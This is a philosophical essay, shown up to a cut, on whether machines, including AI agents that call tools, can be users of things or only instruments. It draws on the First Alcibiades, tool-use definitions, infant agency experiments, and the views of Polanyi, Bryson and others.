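# Using and Being Used: Can a Machine Make Use of Anything?

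## What it is to use something, and to be used

To use something is to select it and apply it as a means to an end. When a carpenter saws a board to the right length, the carpenter is the user, the saw is the instrument, and the board being the right length is the end, the state of affairs the carpenter is trying to bring about. People also use animals, computer programs and one another as instruments.

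People readily say that a carpenter uses a saw, but it sounds odd to say that a sawing machine uses its blade, even if the blade is the same. The machine cuts the board, perhaps faster and straighter than the carpenter would, yet it is more natural to say that somebody uses the machine. This oddity may reflect a real limit on what machines can do, or it may only be a habit of speech.

Not every writer has had this habit, if it is one. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx counts the saws in a sawing-machine among the old hand tools that have become "the implements of a mechanism". He describes a machine proper as a mechanism that "performs with its tools" the operations a workman used to perform with similar ones. So for Marx the machine has tools and works with them, but he does not credit it with any purpose in doing so. In the same chapter, the purpose of machinery belongs to the capitalist, who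 wants surplus-value from it.

### The argument in the First Alcibiades

*Alcibiades 1*, a dialogue that has come down under Plato's name, contains a classical statement of the contrast between a user and the thing used. English readers usually call it the *First Alcibiades* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation dates from 1927). Socrates wants Alcibiades, a young man with great political ambitions, to take care of himself. To do that, Alcibiades must know what his self is, as distinct from his belongings. Shoemaking improves a shoe and gymnastics improves a foot, and someone who looks after only his shoes has not looked after his feet. In the argument about use (129b–130c in the standard numbering), Socrates tries to find the self that the belongings belong to.

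1. Socrates uses speech when he talks, and a shoemaker uses a round tool and a square one when he cuts. The cutter is different from what he cuts with, as the harper is from what he plays on. Alcibiades agrees that the user and the thing he uses are always two different things.
2. The shoemaker cuts with his hands as well as his tools, and he uses his eyes. So he is different from his hands and eyes.
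3. A man uses his whole body too. So a man is different from his body.
4. The man is therefore whatever uses the body. That must be the soul, which also rules the body.
5. As a check, Socrates offers three candidates for what a man is: soul, body, or the two together. The body does not rule itself, so it drops out. The two together cannot be the ruler if one of them has no share in ruling. Only the soul is left.

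Werner (2013), in *The Self-Seeing Soul in the Alcibiades I*, calls the logic suspicious and adds that Socrates himself draws attention to this. Socrates settles for a proof that is tolerable though not exact. One problem is that a shoemaker differs from his hands as a whole differs from its part, so the first three steps leave open that the user of the body is a larger whole that includes the body. Socrates evidently sees this, since he goes on to consider soul and body together. But he rejects that option on the principle that a whole cannot do something unless every part shares in doing it, which is false of many wholes, such as a crew that sails a ship while its cook prepares food.

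A second problem with the argument matters more for machines. At most, it shows that the body does not use itself. It leaves open whether the body, or a hand, uses the shoemaker's knife.

Scholars dispute whether Plato wrote the dialogue, though the quality of its argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. Werner finds the case for Plato's authorship convincing. *Authenticity of the Alcibiades I* (Jirsa, 2009) opens with the historian George Grote's protest that Friedrich Schleiermacher had set up a standard type of Platonism and then rejected whatever departed from it as forgery. The publisher of Renaud and Tarrant's (2015) book on the dialogue complains that doubts about authenticity have needlessly hindered its interpretation.

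### Roles and kinds

The claim that the user and the instrument play different roles in any single act of use is easy to confuse with the claim that they are different kinds of thing. On the second claim, some things use, others are only ever instruments, and a thing's nature decides which it is. Anyone who reasons that a machine is an instrument, and so cannot be a user, has moved from the first claim to the second.

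The user and the instrument have different roles in an act of use, but it doesn't follow that they are different kinds of thing. Suppose three friends want to look over a wall. Anna stands on Ben's shoulders, then Ben stands on Clara's, then Clara stands on Anna's. In each act the user and the instrument are different people, yet none of the three is a mere instrument. To show that some kind of thing can only be an instrument, one needs the further premise that it lacks something every user must have. That premise may be true of machines, but it needs an argument.

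There are real cases in which something that is used can also use things. Aristotle called the slave a living instrument, and slaves used tools themselves. Macaques sometimes seize an infant and hold it up as a shield when another macaque charges, and *Tool Use Beyond Humans* (Dani and Ramsey, 2025) cites this as a case in which the tool is a living animal. That infant could grow up to use other infants in the same way.

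Whether something is an instrument, and of what kind, also depends on the act. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, point out that the same aspirin tablet is a painkiller when taken for a headache and a blood thinner when taken for clots. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, likewise distinguishes users from designers by what they do. Some gardeners discovered that beer keeps slugs off vegetables, and they acted as designers when they worked out that use and passed it on. Houkes leaves open which agents can fill these roles, but he assumes that they have beliefs and intentions, so his analysis does not by itself show that machines can fill them.

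### Four conditions of use

Philosophers of technology and animal behaviour researchers have each worked out an account of what it takes to be a user, and the two accounts fit together fairly well.

Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, hold that to use an artefact is to carry out a use plan for it. A use plan is an ordered series of actions, aimed at the user's goal, in which the user deliberately manipulates the artefact at least once. In their example, John wants dry hair and believes that his hair is wet. He also believes that a blow-dryer will dry it, that electricity is available, and that he knows how to operate the dryer. He dries his hair and then checks the result. If it is still wet, he may carry on, abandon the goal or get a towel. Vermaas and Houkes sort these steps into four phases (goal, means, action and evaluation). They admit that the description is long-winded,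 but offer it as a reconstruction of what a rational user should have believed and decided. They don't claim that John actually thought all of this.

The account covers natural objects, since people can use the sun to dry their hair, and uses that no designer had in mind. Houkes counts baking an egg on the bonnet of a car in Death Valley as using the car. Houkes excludes walking through a park, which would hardly count as carrying out a use plan for the grass, because otherwise nearly everything would be use.

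Dani and Ramsey report that most researchers on animal tool use work from a definition by Shumaker, Walkup and Beck (2011). It defines tool use as "the external employment of an unattached or manipulable attached environmental object" to change, more efficiently, the form, position or condition of something else or of the user itself. The user has to hold and directly manipulate the tool, during or before use, and be "responsible for the proper and effective orientation of the tool". Shumaker, Walkup and Beck meant these requirements to exclude cases such as a rat that has learned to press a lever for a reward. Researchers still have no consensus on a definition, and Dani and Ramsey cite a comparison of the best-regarded ones that found no criterion common to them all.

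Put together, the two accounts suggest four conditions:

- **An end.** There is some state of affairs that the act is to bring about.
- **Selection.** The user picks the thing for what it can do toward that end.
- **Control.** The user directs the thing while applying it.
- **Success or failure.** The end is the measure of whether the act has worked.

The list departs from its sources in places. The animal definition requires a tool to be external to the body, which excludes hands, claws and beaks. The list drops this requirement because use is broader than tool use, and because people ordinarily say, as Socrates does, that a shoemaker uses his hands.

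Control also doesn't require holding the thing controlled. Shumaker, Walkup and Beck end up classing rifle hunting as construction, like nest building, because the shooter never directly manipulates the bullet. Dani and Ramsey object that it is surely closer to hunting with a spear. They seem to be right, and the point will matter for software, which can't hold anything.

The largest departure is that the list of conditions doesn't mention the user's mind. Vermaas and Houkes state the goal, means and evaluation phases in terms of what the user wants or believes, while ethologists, who study animal behaviour, have increasingly tried to define tool use without referring to the animal's psychology. The list leaves out beliefs because including them would make the question about machines depend immediately on whether machines have beliefs. A reader who thinks that an end requires a mind can raise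 the matter under the first heading.

### A crow, a thermostat, a welding robot and an AI agent

A New Caledonian crow called Aigaios meets all four conditions fairly easily. *A novel tool-use mode in animals* records how he tried and failed to pick up a large wooden ball, then tried to insert one of the experimenters' tools into it, which also failed. He came back with a thinner, natural stick, pushed it into a small hole in the ball, lifted the ball on the stick and flew off. The change of stick is selection, and the handling with the beak is control. He also behaved as though the first attempt had failed by some standard. Nobody had offered him food for coming to the table and, as far as the record shows, nobody had trained him to produce this result, so the end, whatever exactly it was, seems to have been his own.

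A thermostat meets fewer of the conditions for using something, though perhaps more than one would expect. It has an end in a thin sense, because it moves the room toward the temperature a householder has set, say 20 degrees. It exercises control of a sort by switching the boiler on and off as the reading changes, and the set temperature is a standard by which it succeeds or fails. It doesn't select the boiler, because an electrician wired it to only one. If it also controlled a heat pump and had a rule for running whichever was cheaper at that hour, it would select in a small way, but hardly anyone would think the extra rule made it a user of boilers.

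A welding robot has much finer control, but whether it selects anything depends on the robot. In *Robot tool use*, Qin, Brawer and Scassellati (2023) adapt the animal definition to machines: a robot uses a tool when it attaches an external object to the end of its arm and manipulates it purposefully to achieve a goal. They contrast a robot that follows a fixed program to cut pizza with one particular knife and a robot that learns to adjust its movements to different knives. A welding arm that repeats one path with one torch, which an engineer chose and bolted on, resembles the first robot. An arm that picks a torch to suit the joint, and corrects its path when a panel sits crooked, would meet the criteria of selection and control as well as many human welders do. Both arms serve the same end, which is to close the seam for the carmaker. Qin and colleagues observe that robots often use human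 tools, and that the goals are then the ones for which people designed those tools.

The last case is an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that takes a series of actions toward a goal, often by operating other software. Suppose a bookkeeper asks one to check a year's invoices against the bank statements. The agent reads the files, and to add up figures it calls a calculator program by writing out the program's name and the numbers for other software to run. In *What Are Tools Anyway?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) here too model their definition on the animal one. They define a tool as a function of a program outside the language model (the AI model that produces the text), and the model writes the calls and the inputs "in order to use the tool". Because the definition contains the word "use", citing it to show that the model is a user would be circular. The usage has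 spread anyway. *Scaffolded Language Models with Language Supervision for Mixed-Autonomy* (2024) adopts the definition, treats "function calling" and "tool" as interchangeable, and even lists a "thinking tool", which turns the model's own reasoning into something it can call.

Of the four conditions, selection depends on how the agent is set up. If the developer has chosen the calculator in advance, the model has nothing to select, but if its input describes five or ten tools, Wang and colleagues explain, the model picks among them. Its control is like the rifleman's, since it sets the inputs and leaves the computation to the other program. It can compare the total with the bank statement and redo the sum if they differ. The bookkeeper supplied the end, reconciled accounts. Wang and colleagues note that a model that only called a calculator would arguably not be an agent, since it would neither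 perceive its surroundings nor act on them, but the model in this example also reads files.

### Whose end it is

Selection, control and a standard of success all come in degrees, and engineers can supply more of each. A doubter may still question selection. Qin and colleagues want an agent to understand how its behaviour connects with the goal, and random exploration would not show that understanding. But handing a robot an unfamiliar knife would test for it, at least roughly, and a robot could pass. Even then, the reluctance about the sawing machine would very likely remain, because the robot welds only because a carmaker wants cars, whereas the crow moved the ball for some reason of its own.

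Jon Dron, a professor at Athabasca University in Canada, argues in *Just a metatool?* that generative AIs (programs that produce text, images or code) are not tools, for much the same reason that a dishwasher is not one. A person loads the dishwasher, but the machine manages the washing. He calls generative AIs tool users, but concedes that they act "with their users' intentions, not their own", and so he prefers the word "metatool", for something that uses tools to do our bidding. Another writer could accept all of Dron's facts and conclude that a thing with only borrowed intentions uses nothing. The two would agree about selection and control but disagree about whether a user must have an end of its own or can serve someone else's.

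People constantly use things for ends that somebody else has set, though the wording in Vermaas and Houkes, whose user "wants" to realise a goal, may seem to favour the stricter answer. An apprentice who saws a board to the master's measure is clearly using the saw. But the apprentice has their own reason for adopting the master's end, such as earning a wage or learning the trade, and the robot apparently has none.

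An *assigned end* is one that a thing serves because a maker or user gave it that end, like the thermostat's 20 degrees. An *own end* belongs to the system, though philosophers disagree about what makes it the system's own. *Operational autonomy* is the capacity to work for long periods without a person directing each step. *Autonomy of ends* is acting on one's own ends and taking on other people's ends only in light of one's own.

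Operational autonomy and autonomy of ends can each exist without the other. A robot that welds all night in an empty factory has a good deal of operational autonomy, but that is no evidence that it has an end of its own. The apprentice, whose master corrects every stroke, has almost no operational autonomy but can still quit and look for another trade.

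## Why machines strike us as things to be used

The intuition about the sawing machine covers only one sense of "use". People do say that a machine uses what it consumes or runs with, as when a car uses petrol or a circular saw uses a 190 mm blade. But it sounds wrong to say that the machine, like a carpenter, used the blade in order to cut the board to length. The intuition is roughly that when a machine applies one thing to another and gets a result, the user is the person who wanted the result.

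An explanation has to cover why people look for a person behind a machine's actions, but not behind a crow's when it picks up a stick. Much of the relevant evidence comes from experiments with infants, who can't yet have learned the habit from the way adults talk.

### Hands and claws

Infants look less and less at an event that repeats, and longer again when something seems new to them. Woodward (1998), in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, used this to find out what infants take a reach to be about. An actor repeatedly reached for the same one of two toys on a small stage until the infants lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The actor now reached either along the old path to the other toy or along a new path to the same toy as before.

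Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped the new toy. Apparently they had understood the earlier reach as aimed at a particular toy, rather than as a movement to the left. Nine-month-olds who instead saw an inanimate object about the size of the actor's arm touch the toy did not show this pattern. A review, *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, adds that infants who watched a rigid stick looked longer at the new path, as if they saw the stick as following a path rather than reaching for a toy.

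Woodward also tested a claw with digits that closed on the toy, because a stick that touches a toy does less than a hand that grasps it. Six-month-olds connected the human hand with its toy but did not connect the claw with its toy. Five-month-olds showed the same effect for the hand, but more weakly.

Not all related findings have held up. Ganglmayer (2019) tested 144 twelve-month-olds in five experiments, and then 104 people in three age groups (11 months, 32 months and adult). The infants anticipated where an action would go from its previous path, whether or not a person performed it. A direct replication of an earlier result by Cannon and Woodward also failed. These experiments don't refute Woodward's findings, because they measured where infants look in advance, while hers measured how long they look afterwards. But they make it risky to rely heavily on the claim that infants generally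 interpret actions by their goals.

Hofer, Hauf and Aschersleben (2005) tested older infants with the claw. According to Bertenthal and Boyer's (2011) summary, twelve-month-olds treated the claw's action as directed at a goal without any help, while nine-month-olds did so only after they had watched an experimenter demonstrate how the claw worked. In her dissertation, *Infant action understanding in the first year of life*, Hofer sets out the hypothesis behind the demonstration, which is that infants may see the claw as a tool that a person operates to reach a goal, and not as an agent. On this reading, the nine-month-olds thought that the person, not the claw, was after the toy.

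This is the closest the infant experiments come to contrasting a user with an instrument. But the demonstration also taught the infants what the claw does, and that alone may have produced the result. *Infants' understanding of actions performed by mechanical devices* (2011) reports a relevant test based on the A-not-B error, in which infants who have repeatedly seen a toy turn up in one hiding place keep searching there after seeing it go into another. The error is some evidence that infants understood the earlier actions as directed at a goal. When claws performed the actions, nine-month-olds searched at chance, even after they had met both the experimenter and the claws. A significant proportion made the error only after learning the claws' function.

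So the infant has to learn what the device is for; familiarity with the person and the device is not enough. It is harder to establish whether the infant then attributes the goal to the operator. Hofer's reading is plausible, but an infant who had only learned that "claws get toys" might behave the same way.

Older children treat the failures of people and devices differently. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something with an object. When given the object, the children did what the adult had been trying to do, though they had never seen it done. When a mechanical device made the same movements, they did not produce the intended act. They seem to have understood that the person was trying to do something, but to have seen the device as only moving.

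Infants also pay attention to why somebody chooses an odd means. Hofer describes an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király in which 14-month-olds watched an adult turn on a light by touching a box with the forehead. The infants copied this more often if the adult's hands were free than if they were occupied, since occupied hands explained why the adult used the forehead. An infant who reasons like this has some grasp of selecting a means, at least when a person does it.

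### Looking for the hand behind the beanbag

In the claw experiments, infants could always see the thing that moved. Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005) asked in *Secret Agents* whether infants look for a person when they can see only the thing the person has moved. Forty 12-month-olds first played with a red beanbag so that they would know it was inanimate. Then an experimenter in a black glove, hidden from view, threw the beanbag over a low wall onto a stage, always from the same side for a given infant.

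The test came after up to ten throws. Once the beanbag landed, half the infants saw a human arm appear, either from the side the beanbag had come from or from the opposite side. The other half saw a toy train roll in instead.

| Experiment | Infants | What flew in | What then appeared | Looking time, same side | Looking time, opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, aged 12 months | beanbag | hand | 6.1 s | 8.1 s |
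| 1 | 20, aged 12 months | beanbag | train | 7.6 s | 7.7 s |
| 2 | 16, aged 12 months | furry puppet | hand | 14.5 s | 12.1 s |
| 3 | 40, aged 10 months | beanbag | hand | 8.4 s | 10.5 s |

Sixteen of the 20 infants in the hand group looked longer when the hand came from the opposite side, so they seem to have expected a hand where the beanbag came from. They had no such expectation about the train, even though it also moved with nobody visibly pushing it. The result was the same for ten-month-olds as for older infants, whether they had handled the beanbag or only seen it lie still for 20 seconds. That counts against the idea that playing with the beanbag had merely taught them to associate it with hands.

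The puppet had legs and googly eyes, and the infants had watched it jump across the stage by itself. When it flew over the wall, they showed no reliable preference for either side. Saxe and colleagues conclude that infants infer a hidden agent when the moving thing is inert, but not when it can move itself. This is the weakest result in the set, because the difference between puppet and beanbag was significant only on a one-tailed test (F(1, 32) = 3.547, p < .05). On the more usual two-tailed test, p would be about .07.

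The puppet was a marionette, and an experimenter was moving it from above on black threads. The infants missed her, though she was moving the puppet just as a person had moved the beanbag. They seem to follow a rule that inert things need a mover and lively things don't. That rule is right about beanbags, but it fails for marionettes, which look lively and still need a mover.

In a follow-up, *Knowing Who Dunnit*, Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007) found that infants of nine and a half months used the position of a hand or an unfamiliar puppet, but not that of a toy train, to predict how the beanbag would move. Infants of seven and ten months inferred where a hand must be from the beanbag's motion, but did not do this for a toy block. So a source of motion needn't be human, as long as it seems able to start things by itself.

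These results may partly explain the adult intuition. Like the beanbag, a sawing machine stays still until somebody sets it moving, so people look for the person who did. If that is the cause, people should be less reluctant to say that a machine uses things when it starts more of its own movements, and they should group a robot arm that picks out parts unprompted with the puppet. Perhaps some people do. But adults know that somebody built the arm and set it to work, so they may look past the arm to that person.

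There is a larger gap between the results and the intuition. The infants inferred a thrower, and a thrower is only a cause of motion. A cat that knocks a vase off a shelf causes the vase to move but doesn't use it for anything. Use also requires a purpose that the movement serves. The results with the claw and the failed attempts suggest that infants connect purposes with people at about the same age, so the parts of the intuition are present early. That children combine them into a belief about use is a guess, though I would not call it a wild one.

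### What things are for, and how people talk about them

By the age of two, children also have beliefs about what artefacts are for. Casler and Kelemen (2005) found that after seeing a new tool used once for a job, two-year-olds treated it as meant for that job and avoided using it for another it could have done. Kelemen had earlier found that young schoolchildren apply this thinking far beyond artefacts, and prefer to say that rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch themselves.

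A belief that machines are for something would help explain why people see them as instruments, but not why people deny that machines use things. A guide dog is for guiding, yet nobody concludes that it can't use a stick to scratch its back. The pointy rocks also show that children can think a thing is for something without having a particular user in mind.

In the theoretical paper *How Our Cognition Shapes and Is Shaped by Technology*, the psychologists Osiurak, Navarro and Reynaud (2018) place the purpose of a tool entirely in "the user's intentions". They imagine future devices that read a person's intention from the brain and then choose both the practical solution and the technical action. The person supplies only the intention, yet Osiurak and colleagues still describe the person as the user. In their account, a machine can take over both selection and control while whoever has the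 goal remains the user, which is the same intuition as in the sawing-machine case.

The experience of handling tools may feed the intuition as well. A person who walks with a white cane feels the kerb at the tip of the cane and hardly notices the handle. Saying that the cane uses something would be as strange as saying that a finger does. This explanation fits canes and hammers but not dishwashers, which people don't feel as part of their bodies. Osiurak and colleagues distinguish tools that extend people from automation, which tends to replace them. Since people have the same intuition about automated machines, the feel of a tool in the hand can be only part of its cause.

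English grammar only partly follows the same line. "The key opened the door" is fine, although somebody must have turned the key, while "the key used its teeth to open the door" sounds odd outside a children's story. "The window broke with a hammer" is bad English because the hammer needs a user and the sentence doesn't provide one. But "the crane lifted the beam with a hook" is fine, so a crane can fill that role.

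"Use" is also less strict than it seems. In a manual, we can write that a saw uses a diamond blade to cut tiles, and the reader understands that the designer chose the blade for that purpose. The sentence would sound odd only if we added that the saw did so reluctantly or to impress someone. So English lets machines be the subject of "use" as long as nobody takes the machine to have reasons. This describes how speakers sort things, but it doesn't explain why they sort them that way, and they could be wrong, just as people still say that the sun rises although it is the Earth that turns.

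### Seeing agents in machines

However, much evidence suggests that people see agents where there are none. Heider and Simmel (1944) showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. Of the 34 viewers asked only to write down what happened, all but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people. *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, from 2026, notes that people easily attribute human qualities to everything from God to computer-animated blobs.

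Beier and Carey (2013) report that even 12-month-olds treat geometric figures as agents if the figures keep approaching the same end point by different routes. Infants of that age also follow the "gaze" of a faceless object if it has beeped and flashed in response to their sounds and waving.

Six-month-olds' failure to see the claw's goal doesn't last, either. According to *The Impact of Action Effects on Infants' Predictive Gaze Shifts*, adults who watch a mechanical claw look ahead to the thing it is about to grasp, even when nothing else marks the claw as an agent. Adults can therefore see a goal in a machine's movements, so if they still deny that the machine is a user and look for one elsewhere, it must be because they think the goal is somebody else's.

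People are especially ready to see an agent when something goes wrong. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, showed 40 six-month-olds a toy horse struggling to open a box. A mechanical claw helped lift the lid for half of them and pushed it shut for the other half. The claw then reached for toys, as in Woodward's experiment. Only the infants who had seen it shut the box treated its reaching as directed at a goal, a significant difference between the groups (F(1, 36) = 6.20, p < .05). However, Hamlin and Baron report that they added four infants to each original group of 16 after finding a marginal interaction, which makes a false positive more likely. They see a parallel in adults, who scold a computer when it fails but rarely praise it when it works.

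In *Anthropomorphism as a Contributor to the Success of Human Tool Use*, Haslam (2023) calls the mistake of treating objects and devices as people "machination". He thinks this mistake helped make humans so good with tools, partly by encouraging children to copy every step of a demonstration, including the pointless ones. The paper is a review that proposes tests of the idea. His shorter version for general readers, *People think tools are people*, opens with people shouting at gadgets that "refuse" to do their simple jobs.

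Shouting at a printer is weaker evidence than it seems against the intuition that machines are things to be used. The person shouting treats the printer as having a will, but the complaint is that it disobeys, like a bad servant, not that it is using the paper for some project of its own.

*Social Cognition Unbound* names three factors that account for much of the variation in how far people humanise things: how readily knowledge about agents comes to mind, how much people want company, and how much they want to understand and control what is in front of them. The third factor would explain why people don't humanise a working saw, since its owner doesn't need to figure anything out about it.

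### Planning without wanting

Surveys of how people perceive minds suggest that experience is the part of using they most deny to machines. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had people compare 13 characters, including a robot, and found that the judgements fell along two dimensions: agency, which covers capacities such as self-control and planning, and experience, which covers capacities such as hunger, fear and pain. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* reports that the robot scored below adult humans on both, but much further below on experience.

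Publications from 2026 describe attitudes to newer systems in similar terms. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* holds that people usually grant machines some agency, because machines are meant to plan and carry out tasks, but regard them as fundamentally lacking experience. *From doubt to trust*, which deals with AI at work, says that people generally attribute high agency to AI. *Rethinking personhood and agency* argues that conversational AI is blurring a once fairly clear boundary between agents and tools, and notes that people thank voice assistants and feel sympathy for robotic pets. These statements summarise earlier research on mind perception and social behaviour, and don't give the share of people who would call AI a tool or an agent if they had to choose.

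People may deny that machines use things because they think machines can't want anything. In the mind surveys, people are willing to say that machines plan, which using a thing seems to require. But Gray, Gray and Wegner's results grouped desire with experience, alongside hunger and pain. If people think that a machine can plan but can't want anything, that would explain why they say the sawing machine does the work and somebody else is using it. They would still accept that the crow uses things, because it evidently gets hungry.

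This explanation fits the evidence better than the others, but it is an inference. None of the studies described here asked people whether a machine that can be used can also use things. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could describe a box being lifted with a hook, vary whether a person, a crow or a robot lifts it, whether the lifter chose the hook, and who wanted the box lifted, and then ask people whether the lifter used the hook. If the intuition is about wanting, people's answers should depend most on who wanted the box lifted, and little on whether a robot chose its own hook.

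### Whether the explanation discredits the intuition

If people think of machines as instruments because every tool they grew up with was used by a person, it doesn't follow that machines can be users. The belief may still be true, whatever its origin. A more careful objection is that people would have formed the belief whether or not it was true of all machines, so their finding it compelling is no evidence that it is.

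Someone who has only ever seen horses in harness might believe that a horse goes where the driver wants and has nowhere of its own to go. She might believe the same about carts, for the same reason. She would be right about carts but wrong about horses, and she couldn't tell from what she had seen which belief was false.

Familiar tools are a biased sample of possible machines. People build and buy machines to serve human ends, so even if a machine could have an end of its own, we would be unlikely to find one among saws and dishwashers. A child could see thousands of these tools and learn nothing about whether a very different machine could have its own ends.

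Psychologists disagree about how much of this thinking children learn. In *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003) contrast the view that young infants attribute goals only to highly familiar actions with the view that they respond to cues in the movement itself, whatever is moving. Hofer reports that some theorists think the system for reading intentional action is inborn. That would not make the intuition good evidence about machines, because natural selection would have shaped such a system long before machines existed.

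The objection is much weaker for ordinary machines. People who look for a person behind a saw or a dishwasher nearly always find one, just as there really was a gloved hand behind the beanbag. But the intuition has no record of success with unfamiliar machines, such as an AI agent that picks its own tools.

The opposite intuition, that machines can use things, is no more reliable. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, suggest that people may have evolved to be "hyperactive agency detectors", because it is safer to hear a lion in every rustle of leaves, and that this may help explain why chatbots seem to have minds. Someone who finds it obvious that a chatbot uses a calculator may likewise be detecting agency that isn't there. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* makes the point that how people experience a system is not evidence that the system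 is sentient. By the same reasoning, it is not evidence that the system is a user.

A defender of the intuition can reply that it rests on an argument, not on the tools people happen to have seen. The argument is that a machine cuts a board only because somebody else wants it cut. This argument is equally good or bad whether or not the person making it has ever seen a tool.

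## The view that a machine only carries out other people's purposes

Written out in full, the argument that a machine cuts a board only because somebody else wants it cut runs as follows.

1. To use a thing is to apply it toward an end of one's own, or toward someone else's end that one has taken on for reasons of one's own.
2. Every end that a machine serves came from people, who gave it that end directly, by building and programming the machine, or indirectly, by training it.
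3. An end that somebody else gave to a thing is not the thing's own.
4. So a machine has no end of its own, and it uses nothing.
5. When a machine applies one thing to another, the user is the person whose end the machine serves.

The first premise allows for an apprentice who cuts wood to the master's measurements but has their own reasons for doing so. The third premise is close to the philosopher Hans Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one.

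The argument looks strongest against the view that a machine could become a user just by getting more complicated. A miller who turns a millstone by hand is using it to grind corn. If he connects the stone to a waterwheel, he is still using it. He could add a governor that slows the stone when the stream runs fast, and then a computer that picks which of two stones to run. Each addition takes over some of his work, but none of them brings in anyone else who wants flour. Similarly, if everybody stopped wanting cars, a welding robot would keep welding until its wire ran out, but the welding would be pointless for everyone, including the robot.

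A series of small steps can still produce something new. A similar series leads from bacteria to crows, and there too no single step obviously produces the first user. So the miller's example shows that complexity alone doesn't make a machine a user, but it doesn't rule out that something else could.

### The person who relies on the machine

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, held that a machine is a machine only for someone who actually or hypothetically relies on it for some purpose. Blum (2009), in *The Immortality of the Intellect Revived*, quotes the passage from the book *Personal Knowledge* in which Polanyi calls the machine "the instrument of a person who relies on it".

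Polanyi had computers in mind. In October 1949 he took part in a symposium on minds and machines at the University of Manchester with the mathematician Alan Turing, and he later published a comment, "The Hypothesis of Cybernetics" (1951). According to Mullins's *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"* (2023), Polanyi argued there that nobody can completely eliminate the "unformalised" elements of a deductive system. *Personal Knowledge* lists some of them: somebody has to know what the symbols mean, take the axioms to assert something, and accept that a proof demonstrates something. A calculator that turns "7 + 5" into "12" has done a sum only for someone who reads those marks as numbers. On this view, when a bookkeeper adds up invoices with a calculator, the bookkeeper does the adding.

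In a lecture he revised in 1953, Polanyi made a similar claim about purposes. Mullins reports that Polanyi thought one must believe that something works, and so achieves some purpose, to identify it as a machine. Polanyi added that no purpose exists unless one shares it or considers it reasonable for somebody else.

This makes every machine someone's instrument but, like the friends who stood on each other's shoulders, not necessarily a mere instrument. Polanyi needed a further difference between machines and minds, and at the symposium he proposed that a machine, unlike a mind, can be fully specified. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that finding the programs inserted into even quite a simple machine would be impossible.

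Today's trained neural networks partly support both men's views. Engineers can print out every number in a network, so in Polanyi's sense they can specify the mechanism. But nobody wrote down what each number is for, and working that out afterwards is very hard. The minutes of the symposium, edited by Blum (2010) in *Michael Polanyi*, also record Turing defining purpose as "use of previous combinations plus trial and error". By that definition, a machine could acquire a purpose by learning. Polanyi would presumably have answered that it was a purpose only for whoever was relying on the machine.

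Heder (2026) argues in *Knowing your robot* that the mistaken approach Polanyi was trying to overcome is still common in debates about the status of robots.

### Goals at one remove

Polanyi attributes a machine's purpose to the person who relies on it, while the computer scientist Joanna Bryson attributes it to the machine's makers and owners. The difference would matter for a stolen robot, which the thief relies on but someone else designed.

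Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, says that people determine a robot's goals and behaviour directly, or indirectly by specifying its intelligence, or more indirectly still by specifying how it acquires that intelligence. She grants that an autonomous robot has, by definition, its own internal motivational structure. But because people choose those motivations, she says, "All their goals are derived from us." She adds that, however indirect the route, robots would not exist if people had not deliberately decided to make them.

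Bryson also explains how a person could use things through a robot. A robot whose only goals come from its owner can be thought of as an extension of the owner, much as a notebook can extend somebody's memory. If an AI assistant books a train ticket on the railway's website, the passenger will say "I booked a ticket online", and that seems right. But a passenger who books through a travel agent can also say "I booked a ticket", and the travel agent certainly used the website too. So the fact that a person acts through an assistant doesn't show that the assistant uses nothing.

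Schlienger, in *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI*, argues from computer code to a conclusion like Bryson's. People write programs, and a program, like any written text, can carry its writers' meaning to another place and time. Schlienger concludes that what looks like a machine's agency is human agency that has been moved elsewhere. Schlienger considers the objection that this fits only simple if-then programs, and replies that natural language also builds complicated meanings out of simple oppositions. This reply deals with complexity but not with learning, since people write the program that trains a network without writing the numbers the training produces.

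### Agents with somebody else's goals

One can agree that all of a machine's main goals come from people and still deny that it is just a tool. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa discusses software that monitors a patient's mental health, learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and suggests a helpline. The software may set sub-goals, but the goal of improving the patient's health belongs to the people who designed and approved the software.

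Popa takes a definition of minimal agency from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009). A minimal agent is distinct from its environment, acts by itself in that environment, and acts according to a goal or norm. The goal doesn't have to be the agent's own, so an AI system can qualify. Popa thinks the term is useful because it separates such systems from hammers. A hammer's shape more or less explains its use, but a learning system arrives at its behaviour through a long and partly unintelligible series of steps, so one has to know what people wanted from it to understand its use.

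She applies the same reasoning to artificial organisms. If scientists made some that could reproduce, perhaps because that was cheaper than building each generation from scratch, the goals of the research project would explain the offspring and their behaviour. This is harder to accept. The project would explain why the organisms exist, but if a few got into a pond and kept feeding there for a century, it would be odd to say they were feeding for the sake of the project.

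### Agency as a gap in our knowledge

Holtgrave's argument in *An Agent or a Tool?* relies much less on where a machine's goals come from. He grants that one can describe an AI as some kind of agent, but asks whether the description explains anything when a person is also involved.

Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot-painter. At first it spoils anything more complicated than a line. The painter learns to give it more detailed commands and learns what to expect from it, until it paints what the painter intends. Two visitors to the gallery then complain that a robot made the picture. Holtgrave thinks they say this only because they lack the painter's practical knowledge, the skill of getting the intended result from the robot. With that knowledge, they would treat the robot like any other painter's tool and blame the painter for any flaw. Likewise, saying that a toaster singed someone's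 hair explains nothing, because the person misused the toaster.

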